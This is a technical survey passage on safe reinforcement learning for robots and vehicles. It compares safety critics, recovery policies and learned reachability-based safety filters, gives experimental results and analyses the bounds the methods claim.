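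The agent then learns a harder task while the critic blocks risky actions. At each step, the system samples several actions from the task policy and gives zero probability to those with scores above the threshold. It picks one of the remaining actions, favouring those the task policy prefers. If every sampled action is above the threshold, the system takes the one with the lowest score. On the simulated robots, this action typically steadied the robot but left it little chance of further reward in that episode. (*Recovery RL*, from the same year, switches to a separate policy instead.) The published procedure updates the task policy in this phase but not the critic.

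Srinivasan and colleagues tested SQRL on three simulated tasks:

- **Navigation.** An agent whose movements contained random errors had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits, either over a narrow bridge between them or by a longer way round. It fell in about 1% of the time during learning.
- **Running.** A four-legged robot learned to run at 0.4 metres per second after pretraining at 0.3. It fell about 5% of the time, while an agent without a critic fell about three times as often.
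- **Turning a cube.** A five-fingered hand had to rotate a cube further than in pretraining. It dropped the cube less often than any rival method, but the agent without a critic became better at the task.

In the navigation task, lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 made the agent take the long way round instead of crossing between the pits.

With the default settings of $\gamma = 0.7$ and a threshold of 0.1, a perfectly trained critic would start vetoing actions only six steps before a certain failure, in running episodes of up to 500 steps. This was evidently enough to prevent many falls. However, the researchers tuned both settings during pretraining because tuning them on the real task would have been dangerous, and a faster robot may need to react earlier than the slower one they used for tuning.

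SQRL's limit on the discounted probability of failure holds only if the critic is already correct for everything the agent experiences and if the pretraining data cover every state and action in the later task. Srinivasan and colleagues make these assumptions only for the analysis and list unfamiliar inputs to the critic as future work.

Another assumption is that every non-failure state has some action that might lead to another non-failure state. In a deterministic environment, this means the agent can always take one more safe step, so a classifier that looked one step ahead would be enough. A robot that is already falling breaks the assumption, and the critic is there to prevent that situation. The limit can also allow states from which failure is certain. With $\gamma = 0.7$, a certain failure seven steps away has a discounted probability of 0.08, which is within a limit of 0.1.

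### Making the critic pessimistic

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues do without the practice phase. Their agent learns the task and the critic together, so the critic has to give useful warnings when it has seen few failures. To make it err on the side of caution, they add a term to the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$\alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

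$D$ is the store of past experience, $\pi$ is the current task policy, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. The first half of the term lowers the risk scores of actions the agent has taken, and the second half raises the scores of actions the task policy would now choose in the same states. These effects cancel when the policy would only repeat its past actions, so the term mainly raises the scores of untried actions that the policy favours. The usual error term still pulls the scores towards the recorded failures.

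This pessimism applies directly only to states already in $D$, because both averages are taken over those states. The term raises the scores of untried actions there, but in a state unlike any in $D$ the network extrapolates, and its score may be too high or too low. For a robot arm, the critic should rate a new movement as risky beside a familiar stack of blocks, but the method gives no reason to expect the same rating beside an unfamiliar stack.

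Later work extends the pessimism to unfamiliar states. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) trains an additional classifier to detect states unlike those in expert demonstrations, and caps the estimated value of those unfamiliar states. This reduced safety violations in four simulated tasks with some loss of reward, but the paper warns that the classifier may be unreliable far from the demonstrations. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), which learns from a fixed set of recorded data, deliberately overestimates the risk of unfamiliar combinations of state and action. Because some risk estimates may still be poor, it also lowers the estimated reward of these combinations to give the agent less reason to try them.

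To choose an action, Bharadhwaj and colleagues sample up to 100 from the task policy. They take the lowest-scoring action among those below a threshold, or the lowest-scoring one overall if none passes. If the system always draws all 100, both rules select the same action and the threshold makes no difference. It is also extremely strict. The formula is

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat V),$$

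where $\chi$ is the permitted rate of failures per episode and $\hat V$ is the rate in the previous round of training. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\chi = 0.03$, the threshold is at most 0.0003, and it becomes negative as soon as more than 3% of episodes fail. In practice, the agent probably spent much of its training taking the least risky of 100 samples.

Across five simulated tasks, in which agents had to avoid traps, push blocks or walk on four legs, the method caused up to 50% fewer failures during training than earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. The comparison included a safety critic made of 20 networks. Failures still occurred when the permitted failure rate was zero, because the critic was inaccurate at first. The average failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

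It is less certain that pessimism causes the improvement. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for $\alpha$, which sets the strength of the pessimism term, and found nearly the same performance. Much of the benefit may therefore come from choosing the safest of many samples.

### Testing the bound on failures

Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the failure rate after each update of the task policy is at most

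$$\chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + M\,\epsilon_C, \qquad \text{with the multiplier } M = \frac{\gamma\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\chi$ is again the permitted rate, and $\zeta$ is the error from estimating the failure rate with a limited number of episodes. The advantage of an action in this setting is how much riskier it is than the old policy's average action in the same state. $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates this advantage, and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest absolute value of the new policy's expected advantage in any state. $\delta$ limits how far the policy may change in one update.

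The experiments used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$. The last term is then

$$\frac{0.1414 \times 0.99}{0.0001}\,\epsilon_C \approx 1{,}400\,\epsilon_C.$$

An upper bound on a probability is informative only if it is below 1. Even leaving the other terms aside, that would require $\epsilon_C$ to be less than about 0.0007, meaning the update could change the average risk of the next action by at most 0.07 percentage points in any state. The only upper limit the paper can place on $\epsilon_C$ in advance is 2, which makes the last term 2,800.

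The critic's pessimism could in principle cancel the bound's last term, because $\Delta$ is multiplied by 100 and subtracted. In the worst case, the paper's condition requires $\Delta$ to exceed 28. But $\Delta$ is the difference between two advantages, each between −1 and 1 when the scores are probabilities, so it cannot exceed 2. Smaller policy changes require less pessimism. If $\epsilon_C$ is 0.01, a $\Delta$ of 0.14 is enough, though that is still a large overestimate in a system whose threshold is at most 0.0003. According to the paper's appendix, a critic that greatly overestimated risk would leave the agent no acceptable action, so the researchers stop after 100 samples and accept that the guarantee fails early in training.

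A smaller $\gamma$ would tighten the bound. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the multiplier falls from 1,400 to about 13, but the critic then accounts for failures only about a tenth as far ahead. Reducing $\delta$ also helps, but $\delta$ must be one in a million to bring the multiplier down to 14, and the task policy would then learn very slowly. The theorem shows what makes an update risky. At the settings used, however, the bound often gives no information about the actual failure rate, so support for the method comes from its experiments.

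### Replacing the discounted score

Several recent designs replace the discounted probability of failure with a quantity that is easier to interpret or learn. Eisele and colleagues give their filter one point for every step it keeps the system within a safe set and a large penalty when the system leaves. The filter's value is then a lower bound on the expected time to failure, which an engineer can compare with the time a robot needs to stop.

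*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates the chance of safely reaching a target set of states. This reverses the direction of the error caused by discounting. In a deterministic environment, a safe arrival $N$ steps away scores $\beta^N$, where $\beta$ is the discount factor, so the critic underestimates the chance of safely reaching a distant target set. A failure critic underestimates distant danger, which is a worse error for a veto.

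Jang and colleagues avoid choosing a time horizon. Under a fixed policy in a noisy world, the probability of still being safe eventually shrinks by the same factor at every step, wherever the system started. Starting near danger rather than far from it changes this probability only by a constant multiplier. Their critic learns the shared factor, which measures the safety of the policy as a whole, and the multiplier for each state and action. They used the critic to choose among candidate actions for a real robot arm preparing food. The mathematics assumes that the system can get from any safe state to any other before failing. The factor and the multipliers also change whenever the policy does.

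A simpler approach is to predict only near-term violations. *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) does this and lets the agent seek reward only among actions whose predicted risk is below a limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) provides the most thorough test of how far ahead to predict.

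The critic estimates whether a four-legged robot will stay on its feet for the next $H$ steps. The horizon is "receding" because it moves forward with the robot. Each moment in a recorded episode is labelled unsafe if a fall followed within $H$ steps, and safe otherwise. These labels don't depend on the critic's own estimates, although a separate term in the loss encourages consistent scores from one step to the next. Unsafe moments further from the fall count for less in training because their connection to it is less certain.

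Ju, Peters and Arenz keep safe and unsafe moments in separate stores and draw 80% of each training batch from the unsafe one, so that the critic can still recognize falls as they become rare. They also train five networks and give more weight to the one with the lowest score. When the combined score is too low, the system adjusts the proposed action slightly in the direction that raises the score fastest, rather than replacing it.

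The researchers trained the robot on flat simulated ground, then tested it with stronger pushes on flat and uneven ground. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and intervened too often, which reduced the reward and sometimes the success rate as well. Looking further ahead is therefore not always safer, even apart from the needless blocks, because distant outcomes are harder to learn. (The paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5 steps, so it is unclear which value produced the main results.)

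Ju, Peters and Arenz compared their critic with a fall predictor modelled on an earlier system called SafeFall. They calculated error rates using only the last five steps of each episode.

| | Receding-horizon critic | SafeFall-style predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Falls missed, flat ground | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| Falls missed, uneven ground | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms, flat ground | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| False alarms, uneven ground | 6.1% | 1.3% |
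| Average warning, flat ground | 30 steps | 12 steps |
| Average warning, uneven ground | 25 steps | 17 steps |

The new critic missed fewer falls and warned earlier, but it raised more false alarms. The paper also reports an overall accuracy of about 60% for both predictors, which is inconsistent with such low error rates, so the figures are more useful for comparing the two predictors than as absolute values.

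The critic's miss rate more than doubled from flat ground to uneven ground, which it had not trained on. False alarms became slightly rarer, though they should have become more common if the critic's built-in pessimism had responded fully to the unfamiliar terrain.

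## What replaces a vetoed action: substitutes and recovery policies

Vetoing an action always means substituting another, because an agent cannot do nothing. A car at motorway speed travels about three metres in a tenth of a second whether or not it receives a new command, a drone whose motors stop will fall, and even a robot arm holding still uses its motors to resist gravity. Designers therefore have to choose the substitute, and a correct veto does not help if that substitute also leads to an accident.

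### Single-step substitutes

The simplest substitute is one fixed action, such as moving the paddle up in Pong. This works when the same action is safe in every state where an action might be vetoed, but few machines have such an action. Braking hard is the right response when a car approaches a stationary lorry, but it can cause a skid on a wet bend. A drone cannot hover on a fixed command because it must keep adjusting its motors to stay level.

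The system can instead take the task policy's highest-ranked action that the veto accepts. If there are only a few possible actions, it can rule out the unacceptable ones before the task policy chooses, which researchers call masking. Motor commands vary continuously, so the system cannot check them all, but it can resample as SQRL does. These substitutes keep the agent close to its task, but they only work if the task policy can produce a safe alternative. For example, if the policy strongly favours lifting a wedged block, a hundred samples may all be slight variations of the same lift.

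Projection changes the proposed action just enough to make it acceptable. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey with its own benchmark, found that replacing the action outright worked better than projection or masking. Projection puts the new action on the border of the safe set, so the survey suggests aiming for a point some distance inside. The survey covers formally verified safe sets, whose borders can be trusted. A margin is more important with a learned veto, because the learned border may not match the real one.

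All these methods choose one action at a time. Getting out of trouble often takes several actions in the right order, such as loosening the grip and backing away before moving sideways. The system needs a second policy to choose such a sequence.

### Resetting to the start

Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained a reset policy alongside the task policy to return the agent to its starting state after each attempt, so that it could try again without human help. If the reset policy earns a reward of 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, its value estimate for an action is the probability that a reset would still succeed afterwards. Before each step, the system checks this estimate for the task policy's proposed action. If it is too low, the system discards the action and the reset policy takes over early.

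The same training produces both the veto and the rescue, and the veto depends directly on what the reset policy can do. At first the reset policy can return from only a few states, so it interrupts the agent often. As it improves, the agent may go further.

Eysenbach and colleagues counted how often a person would have had to reset the simulated agent by hand. When a robot arm had to push a puck without knocking it out of reach, their method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training to reach the same final reward, although it learned somewhat more slowly. For a two-legged runner on a clifftop, the method needed about a tenth as many resets as ordinary training and reached a much higher final reward, probably because the runner spent less time stuck at the bottom of the cliff.

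A full reset is often unnecessary. A robot that nearly knocks over a cup while clearing a table only has to move its hand back, not return every dish to its place. Thananjeyan and colleagues make this objection and aim for a nearby safe state instead. Some jobs, such as slicing bread, cannot be undone, but the method assumes that the agent can return from at least one of the best outcomes. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has reached that state, or a similar one, and needed a manual reset.

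### Recovery RL step by step

Recovery RL reduces the need to discover dangers during the task by giving the agent examples of failure in advance. It works as follows:

1. The designers collect data that include violations, meaning breaches of the safety rule. For the maze tasks, they placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest wall. For the red-block task, they collected 20,000 single steps, 363 of which contained a toppled block. These data need not include any successful attempts at the task.
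2. The system pretrains a safety critic on the data, using the same failure-probability recursion as SQRL. It also pretrains a recovery policy to lower the critic's score.
3. At each step of the task, the agent carries out the task policy's proposed action unless the critic's score for it exceeds a threshold, in which case the recovery policy acts instead.
4. The system saves two versions of the step. The critic and recovery policy receive the action that the agent carried out, and the task policy receives the action that it proposed.
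5. The system updates the critic and both policies, then repeats the process from step 3.

Relabelling means saving the proposed action as if the agent had carried it out. Suppose the task policy proposes closing the gripper beside a wedged block, and the recovery policy backs the arm away. Without relabelling, the task policy would learn what happens when the arm backs away, but not that proposing to close the gripper leads to this result, so it might keep making the same proposal. Relabelling lets it learn that the proposal leads to no reward, which also changes its incentives. The safety critic must receive the action actually carried out, or it would learn that closing the gripper is safe.

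Relabelling suits Recovery RL because its task policy learns from stored past experience. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) argue that it biases algorithms that learn only from the current policy's latest attempts. When they adapted it to one such algorithm and tested it on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the robot did not reach the target reward in any of ten runs. Their own method reached it in all ten by leaving recovery steps out of the main policy update and separately imitating successful recoveries.

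Recovery RL's critic estimates risk for the composite policy. *RECREG* (2026) instead trains a backup policy to be as safe as possible and lets the task policy act wherever that backup could keep the system safe. The task policy gets more freedom as the backup improves, but safety depends on the backup taking over in time.

### How well Recovery RL worked

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method in six simulated tasks, with ten random seeds for each. Two involved steering a point past obstacles, two involved mazes (one seen only through camera images), and two involved lifting the red block, in one case while another arm moved through the workspace. They compared the method with an agent that ignored safety and with five earlier safety methods. Four of the five used the same pretrained critic, so the comparison mainly tested how best to use its warnings. One of the five, SQRL, combines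 resampling with a penalty for risk.

The measure was the number of successes plus 1, divided by the number of violations plus 1. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times better than that of the next best method. The other methods often completed the task about as many times but had many more violations. When violations are rare, a single one can change this ratio greatly. An agent with 99 successes and no violations scores 100, and one violation would halve that score. The largest multiples may therefore reflect only a few violations.

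The physical test used a da Vinci surgical robot. Using only camera images, the robot had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching plastic obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio was three times better than the next best, with three runs per method. The experiment is encouraging evidence that Recovery RL works on hardware. But the only other safety method tested on the robot added the critic's risk estimate to the task policy's objective as a penalty, so the experiment does not compare recovery with resampling.

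Thananjeyan and colleagues then removed parts of the method in the red-block task:

- Without pretraining, performance was much worse. Stopping updates to the critic and recovery policy after pretraining did much less harm.
- Without relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.
- With 1,000 steps of offline data instead of 20,000, the method still worked well, but it got much worse with less than that.

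If the smaller dataset had the same proportion of violations, it contained only about 18 toppled blocks. That is few accidents to arrange, but the task never varied and the agent received object positions directly rather than through a camera.

### When the alarm works and the rescue fails

For each violation that still happened, Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control. The table shows the share of violations that occurred during recovery for the two versions of the policy they tested, model-free and model-based. It omits the two obstacle courses, where there were almost no violations.

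| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Red block | 95% | 98% |
| Maze, position known | 83% | 86% |
| Maze, camera images | 72% | 58% |
| Red block with moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

In the red-block task and both mazes, the critic had usually flagged the danger before the agent failed. More accurate warnings would not have prevented these failures unless they also came earlier. On the surgical robot, every violation happened while the task policy was in control, so the critic had missed the danger. With the moving arm, both kinds of failure were common.

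These figures don't show whether recovery failed because the recovery policy was weak or because the alarm came late, since Thananjeyan and colleagues count both as recovery failures. Their settings suggest that late alarms were at least part of the problem. In the red-block task, with a discount factor of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.35, an accurate critic would trigger model-based recovery only six steps before a violation that was certain to occur. The model-free version used 0.75 and 0.25, which gives four steps. A block counts as toppled once it has tilted by 15 degrees, and it may already be tipping when recovery starts.

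Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the alarm could call a human supervisor when a recovery policy is hard to learn. This would help only if the warning gave the supervisor enough time to react. At the speed of the robot in *Robot Learning on the Job*, a six-step warning lasts 0.8 seconds, less than half the operator's reaction time.

Model-based recovery did much better than model-free recovery in the two block tasks. The model-free version is a network that outputs the action with the lowest risk score in the current state. The model-based version uses a learned model to simulate many sequences of 15 actions, adds up the critic's scores along each one, and takes the first action of the sequence with the lowest total. Thananjeyan and colleagues think this makes up for errors in the critic. A network that searches for the lowest score tends to find actions whose scores are wrongly low,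 but one wrong score has less effect on a total over 15 steps. Planning also helps when an escape takes several coordinated movements, whereas in a maze it may be enough to move away from the wall. They did not test this explanation, and their tuned settings gave the model-based version two more steps of warning in both block tasks, which may account for part of the difference.

### Who collects data near danger

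A recovery policy needs experience close to failure, but a good veto keeps the agent away from those situations. Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately provoked failures, and their tests without pretraining show how much the method depended on this. Letting the recovery policy experiment during the task is risky on a real robot because it makes its mistakes where there is the least room for error. *SEVI* (2026) gives this as one reason for not learning recovery online.

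Daneshmand and colleagues trained recovery policies in simulation from a wide range of random starting postures, then kept them fixed while the main policy learned. Robots learning to walk or run with these policies fell 21 to 255 times less often than robots without a recovery policy. The counts exclude falls during the recovery policies' own training, which would matter if that training took place on a real robot.

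The quality of the rescue still varied greatly. On Ant, 8.7% of interventions ended in a fall, over 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah, a simulated runner that moves in only two dimensions. Balancing in three dimensions is harder, but Ant's recovery policy was also trained with a strong penalty for large motor commands. Such a penalty can make ordinary movement smoother, but it limited how forcefully the policy could correct a fall.

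Other task policies can also provide examples of recovery. *RoboRecover* (2026) looked for simulated situations where a robot policy called π0.5 recovered less than 40% of the time but at least one other policy recovered more than 60% of the time. The successful attempts, which showed that recovery was possible where π0.5 usually failed, became training data for a separate correction policy.

### Intervening before it is too late

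A recovery policy also needs enough physical capacity to act. A drone that is already using nearly all its thrust to follow a path has little left to stop a fall, even one it predicts. Mahajan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAYA*, studied this problem in vehicles whose controller repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to find the best sequence of commands for the near future, carries out the first command and plans again.

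RAYA uses a network trained to predict how close the vehicle will come to failure over the coming steps. One version of the system used this prediction to correct the chosen command after planning, much as a veto does, and another used it as a constraint during planning. The full system also let the vehicle give up part of its task when recovery became difficult. For example, the drone could drift off its path to stay level. The table shows the share of simulated episodes in which the vehicle avoided failure, across disturbances from mild to almost impossible to recover from.

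| Controller | Drone | Car on slippery patches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner | 34.2% | 35.9% |
| Correction after planning | 34.5% | 39.4% |
| Constraint during planning | 37.5% | 40.6% |
| RAYA | 40.8% | 48.7% |

Correcting the finished plan barely helped the drone. Using the same prediction during planning raised survival by three percentage points, so the timing of the intervention mattered. For the car, most of the improvement came from relaxing the task.

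The difference was much larger in flights with a real 35-gram drone in artificial wind. In half the flights, the drone carried an attachment that upset its aerodynamics, and in the others one motor received only 60% of its intended command. RAYA completed all ten six-lap missions, although the drone touched the floor once, while the three other controllers completed none. When corrections came after planning, at least 93% of those attempted were impossible within the drone's limits. No version tested in these flights constrained the planning but kept the task fixed, so it is unclear how much of RAYA's success came from each change.

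RAYA cannot be applied directly to a neural-network task policy, because it has no optimisation problem to constrain. Mahajan and colleagues list learned policies as future work. With RAYA, designers must still choose which signals the predictor uses and which parts of the task the vehicle may sacrifice.

### Returning control to the task policy

Recovery RL chooses which policy acts at every step, so the two policies can keep alternating. For example, the recovery policy might move the gripper away from a block until the risk score drops below the threshold, and the task policy then moves it straight back. No block falls, but the agent makes no progress, and each approach is another chance for the critic to underestimate the risk. Relabelling should eventually teach the task policy to try something else. But if the task policy has stopped learning, it may repeat the cycle until the episode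 ends.

Keeping the recovery policy in control for longer can reduce repeated switching. The correction policy in *RoboRecover* acts for 30 steps before returning control. Daneshmand and colleagues return control once the robot's height and tilt are back within set limits. A reset policy continues until the agent is back at the start, which leaves it far from the danger but takes the most time. Designers could also use two thresholds, so that recovery starts at a high risk score and ends only at a much lower one.

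None of these rules for returning control ensures that the task policy will then behave differently. A fixed recovery period may end while the agent is still in danger, and an agent that has fully recovered may return to the same danger. Frequent changes of control also complicate learning. The theoretical argument that Recovery RL's task policy will improve assumes that the critic and recovery policy stay fixed after pretraining, but in practice both keep changing.

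### Certifying the recovery

Control engineers can sometimes prove in advance where a recovery will work. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Recoverability, Not Invariance*, certify only the recovery controller, and let the vehicle use any task controller until it is about to leave the region where recovery is certain. This region is a tube around a safe reference path. If the vehicle switches at time $\tau$ while inside the tube, its distance $d$ from the path then satisfies

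$$d(t) \le e^{-\kappa(t-\tau)}\, d(\tau),$$

where $\kappa$ is the rate of recovery. For their simulated drone, $\kappa$ was 0.14 per second, so the distance at least halves about every five seconds. With wind or errors in the model, the vehicle still stays inside a tube of radius $r$ if these disturbances increase the distance by no more than $\kappa r$ per second. The monitor predicts the task controller's path and switches before it leaves the tube.

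The drone had to fly past an obstacle of uncertain size. Its task controller assumed an obstacle much smaller than the real one, while the recovery controller allowed for the largest possible one. All 20 flights were safe, and they took 22.5% less time than flights with a filter that continually blended the two controllers' commands. In seven flights, the drone reached the edge of the tube before the planned switch, but switching there still worked. However, the certified region was narrow, extending at most 8 cm from the recovery path.

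Berrueta and colleagues also tested the method on a full-size racing car in the rain, at up to 20 metres per second. During a 30-minute run, the car switched to a more cautious line eight times and recovered each time. The onboard computer used simplified versions of the checks. The proof applies only if the recovery controller performs as designed on a wet track.

A learned recovery policy usually has no such tube. Its critic estimates the risk of each action, but does not provide a proven region where recovery works or a limit on the disturbances the policy can withstand. The certificates in these experiments depend on equations for how the vehicle moves under the recovery controller, which are rarely available for a policy that handles objects using camera images. Berrueta and colleagues suggest learning certificates from recorded recoveries, since each one is evidence about where recovery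 is possible. They also have not yet certified the return to the task, so although the racing car went back to its faster line between recoveries, the proof covers only the switch away from that line.

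## Safety filters trained inside a learned world model

Control engineers use reachability analysis to compute the viability kernel, which is the set of states from which a system can still avoid failure, along with the actions that avoid failure from those states. This method requires equations for how the system moves, and nobody has such equations for a bag of sweets or a pan of melting wax. A latent safety filter replaces the equations with a world model learned from recordings.

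### The worst moment on the best escape

Reachability analysis starts from a margin function, written $\ell(s)$, which is positive in acceptable states and negative in failure states. The safety value of a state is the lowest margin the system would meet if it took the best possible escape from there:

$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V(s')\right\}$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. The maximum selects the action with the best future, and the minimum keeps the worst moment along that path. If the value is negative, every path leads to failure. The filter blocks actions that lead to such states and substitutes the action with the highest value.

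Suppose a robot arm moves a glass on a table. The margin is the distance from the glass to the table's edge in centimetres, or −5 once the glass has fallen. The arm can leave a standing glass where it is or move it between two spots, 30 cm and 10 cm from the edge. From the 10 cm spot, it can also shove the glass, which then slides over the edge too fast for the arm to catch.

The table compares the safety value with the discounted failure probability from the earlier section on safety critics, using $\gamma = 0.9$. The careless policy always moves the glass to the nearer spot, then shoves it or pulls it back with equal probability.

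| State of the glass | Margin | Safety value | Failure probability, careless policy | Failure probability, best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing, 30 cm from edge | 30 | 30 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Standing, 10 cm from edge | 10 | 10 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Sliding, 2 cm from edge | 2 | −5 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fallen | −5 | −5 | 1 | 1 |

No action can save the sliding glass, so its value is negative even though its margin is positive. Under the careless policy, the failure probability is high even when the glass is 30 cm from the edge, so a veto with a threshold of 0.5 would fire in every state. The safety value does not depend on the task policy, so one filter can supervise many policies. However, the filter is reliable only if the fallback policy can carry out the escape that the value is based on.

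The safety value works less well when an action can have several results, because a common version of the recursion averages the value of the next state. If a shove has a 30% chance of starting a slide that breaks the glass, and otherwise leaves the glass 10 cm from the edge, the average is $0.3 \times (-5) + 0.7 \times 10 = 5.5$, and the filter would allow the shove. A failure-probability critic that assumed the best policy afterwards would score the shove at 0.24, well above SQRL's default threshold of 0.1.

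### The discounted form

Reinforcement learning cannot rely on the recursion as it stands, because wrong answers can also satisfy it. In the glass example, a network that gives every state a value of −5 satisfies the recursion, because the best next state is always worth −5 and the minimum is therefore −5 as well.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem with a discounted form that mixes in some of the current margin:

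$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V(s')\right\}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the first update for the glass 30 cm from the edge gives $0.1 \times 30 + 0.9 \times (-5) = -1.5$, and further updates raise the value to 30. Each round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the update is a contraction mapping and has only one solution. Fisac and colleagues checked the learned values against exact solutions for small problems, then applied the method to simulated systems with up to 18 state variables.

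Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, note that the discounted value approaches the original value as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A lower $\gamma$ makes learning more stable but, as with a failure-probability critic, hides distant failures. Suppose the glass is sliding towards the edge at 2 cm per step and cannot be stopped. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its value is negative only during the last five steps before the fall, so a filter that waits for a negative value would allow a shove that starts a longer slide. With $\gamma = 0.9999$, the value is negative for more than 200 steps. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar distortion in an earlier discounted method, which can make the computed safe set too large or too small.

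### Why images and spills defeat the classical method

The classical method stores a value for every point on a grid of states. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), a grid with 101 points per variable has 10,201 points for two variables and more than a trillion for six, which would take several terabytes to store. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* puts the practical limit at about six variables. An arm with seven joints has 14 variables, a position and a speed for each joint, not counting the objects it handles, and a 128-by-128-pixel colour image contains 49,152 numbers.

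Reinforcement learning removes the need for a grid, but the designers must still supply a margin function and a simulator or equations of motion. For a robot lifting an open bag of sweets, they would have to model how the gripper, soft bag, sweets and table interact, and write a formula for "spilled" even though the camera cannot see where the sweets are inside the bag. Almost anyone, however, can recognise a spill in a photograph once it has happened.

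### Building a latent safety filter

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a filter that needs only recordings and labels for visible failures. To test it with a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles, they recorded 1,300 attempts. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them, picked up the bag without spilling in 150, and spilled sweets in the other 150. The spill recordings are essential because the filter can only guard against outcomes its world model can predict.

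The world model has two parts. An encoder compresses the camera images into a set of numbers called the latent state, and a transition model predicts the next latent state from recent ones and the robot's actions. The encoder is DINOv2, an image network that others had already trained on a large image collection. The researchers left it unchanged and trained only the transition model on their recordings.

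Next, they marked the first frame in each recording where a spill was visible and treated all later frames as failures. This took one person about 2.5 hours, or seven seconds per recording. A small network learned from these labels to output a positive number for latent states before a spill and a negative number afterwards. This failure classifier replaces the margin function. As with a safety critic, training then links failures to the earlier actions that lead to them.

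The researchers then trained the safety value and a fallback policy with the discounted recursion, using $\gamma = 0.9999$. Each practice run started from the latent state of a recorded image and continued with the world model's predictions, so this stage caused no real spills. In a simpler driving task, they limited these runs to 25 steps because longer predictions could drift away from the recorded data.

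In use, the filter decides 15 times per second whether to allow the task policy's proposed action. The world model predicts the latent state that would follow the action, and the robot carries it out if that state's value is above 0.3. Otherwise the fallback policy acts. In theory the threshold could be zero, but a higher one allows for errors in the learned parts.

The classifier is an imperfect substitute for a real margin because its output doesn't measure distance from danger. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura (2025) found that classifier-based values jump suddenly near danger, which makes small corrections difficult. A filter with a smoother margin could adjust actions gradually and completed twice as many tasks as earlier filters that switched to a fallback policy.

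### Results in simulation and on a real arm

Nakamura and colleagues first tested their filter on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around an obstacle. The problem has only three state variables, so they could compare the filter with an exact solution. The filter learned from images and the car's heading. On this simple task, it performed nearly as well as a second filter that also learned by reinforcement learning but knew the exact state and equations. The image-based filter wrongly rated 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe, compared with 1.1% and 0.8% for the second filter. Its fallback policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states where escape was possible, and the second filter's policy did so from 246.

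They then used a version of the block task from *Recovery RL*, in which the arm lifts a green block from between two red ones. The arm may touch or tilt the red blocks but must not topple them. In one recorded failure, the safety value became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the failure classifier reacted only at step 28, after they had fallen.

For comparison, the researchers trained an SQRL-style critic in the same world model, with its own fallback policy. It therefore differed from the other filter mainly in estimating the probability of failure rather than the safety value. Each version made 50 attempts.

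| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Failure probability, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Failure probability, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Safety value | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The robot toppled blocks in 10 attempts with the safety-value filter and in 11 with the stricter failure-probability filter, so the two were about equally safe. But the stricter filter almost always prevented the robot from completing the task. The researchers tested the failure-probability critic at only two thresholds, and one between them might have balanced safety and task completion better.

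The real-arm test used a deliberately flawed task policy. Its training demonstrations used bags with the opening sealed inside, so the policy learned to lift a bag by its closed end. Without the filter, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts, often losing about 85% of the bag's contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15, losing a single sweet in three of those attempts and 24% of the contents in the fourth. A well-trained policy dropped one sweet in 15 attempts both with and without the filter, which suggests that the filter rarely interfered when it was not needed.

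The same filter worked with a human operator. It stopped the person from pulling the bag up sharply by its closed end, slowed sideways movements, and did not intervene when the person lifted the bag by its open end. But the filter is specific to spilling, and a new safety rule would normally require a new safety value. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by letting the user specify the failure with an image while the filter is in use.

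### Dangers missing from the latent state

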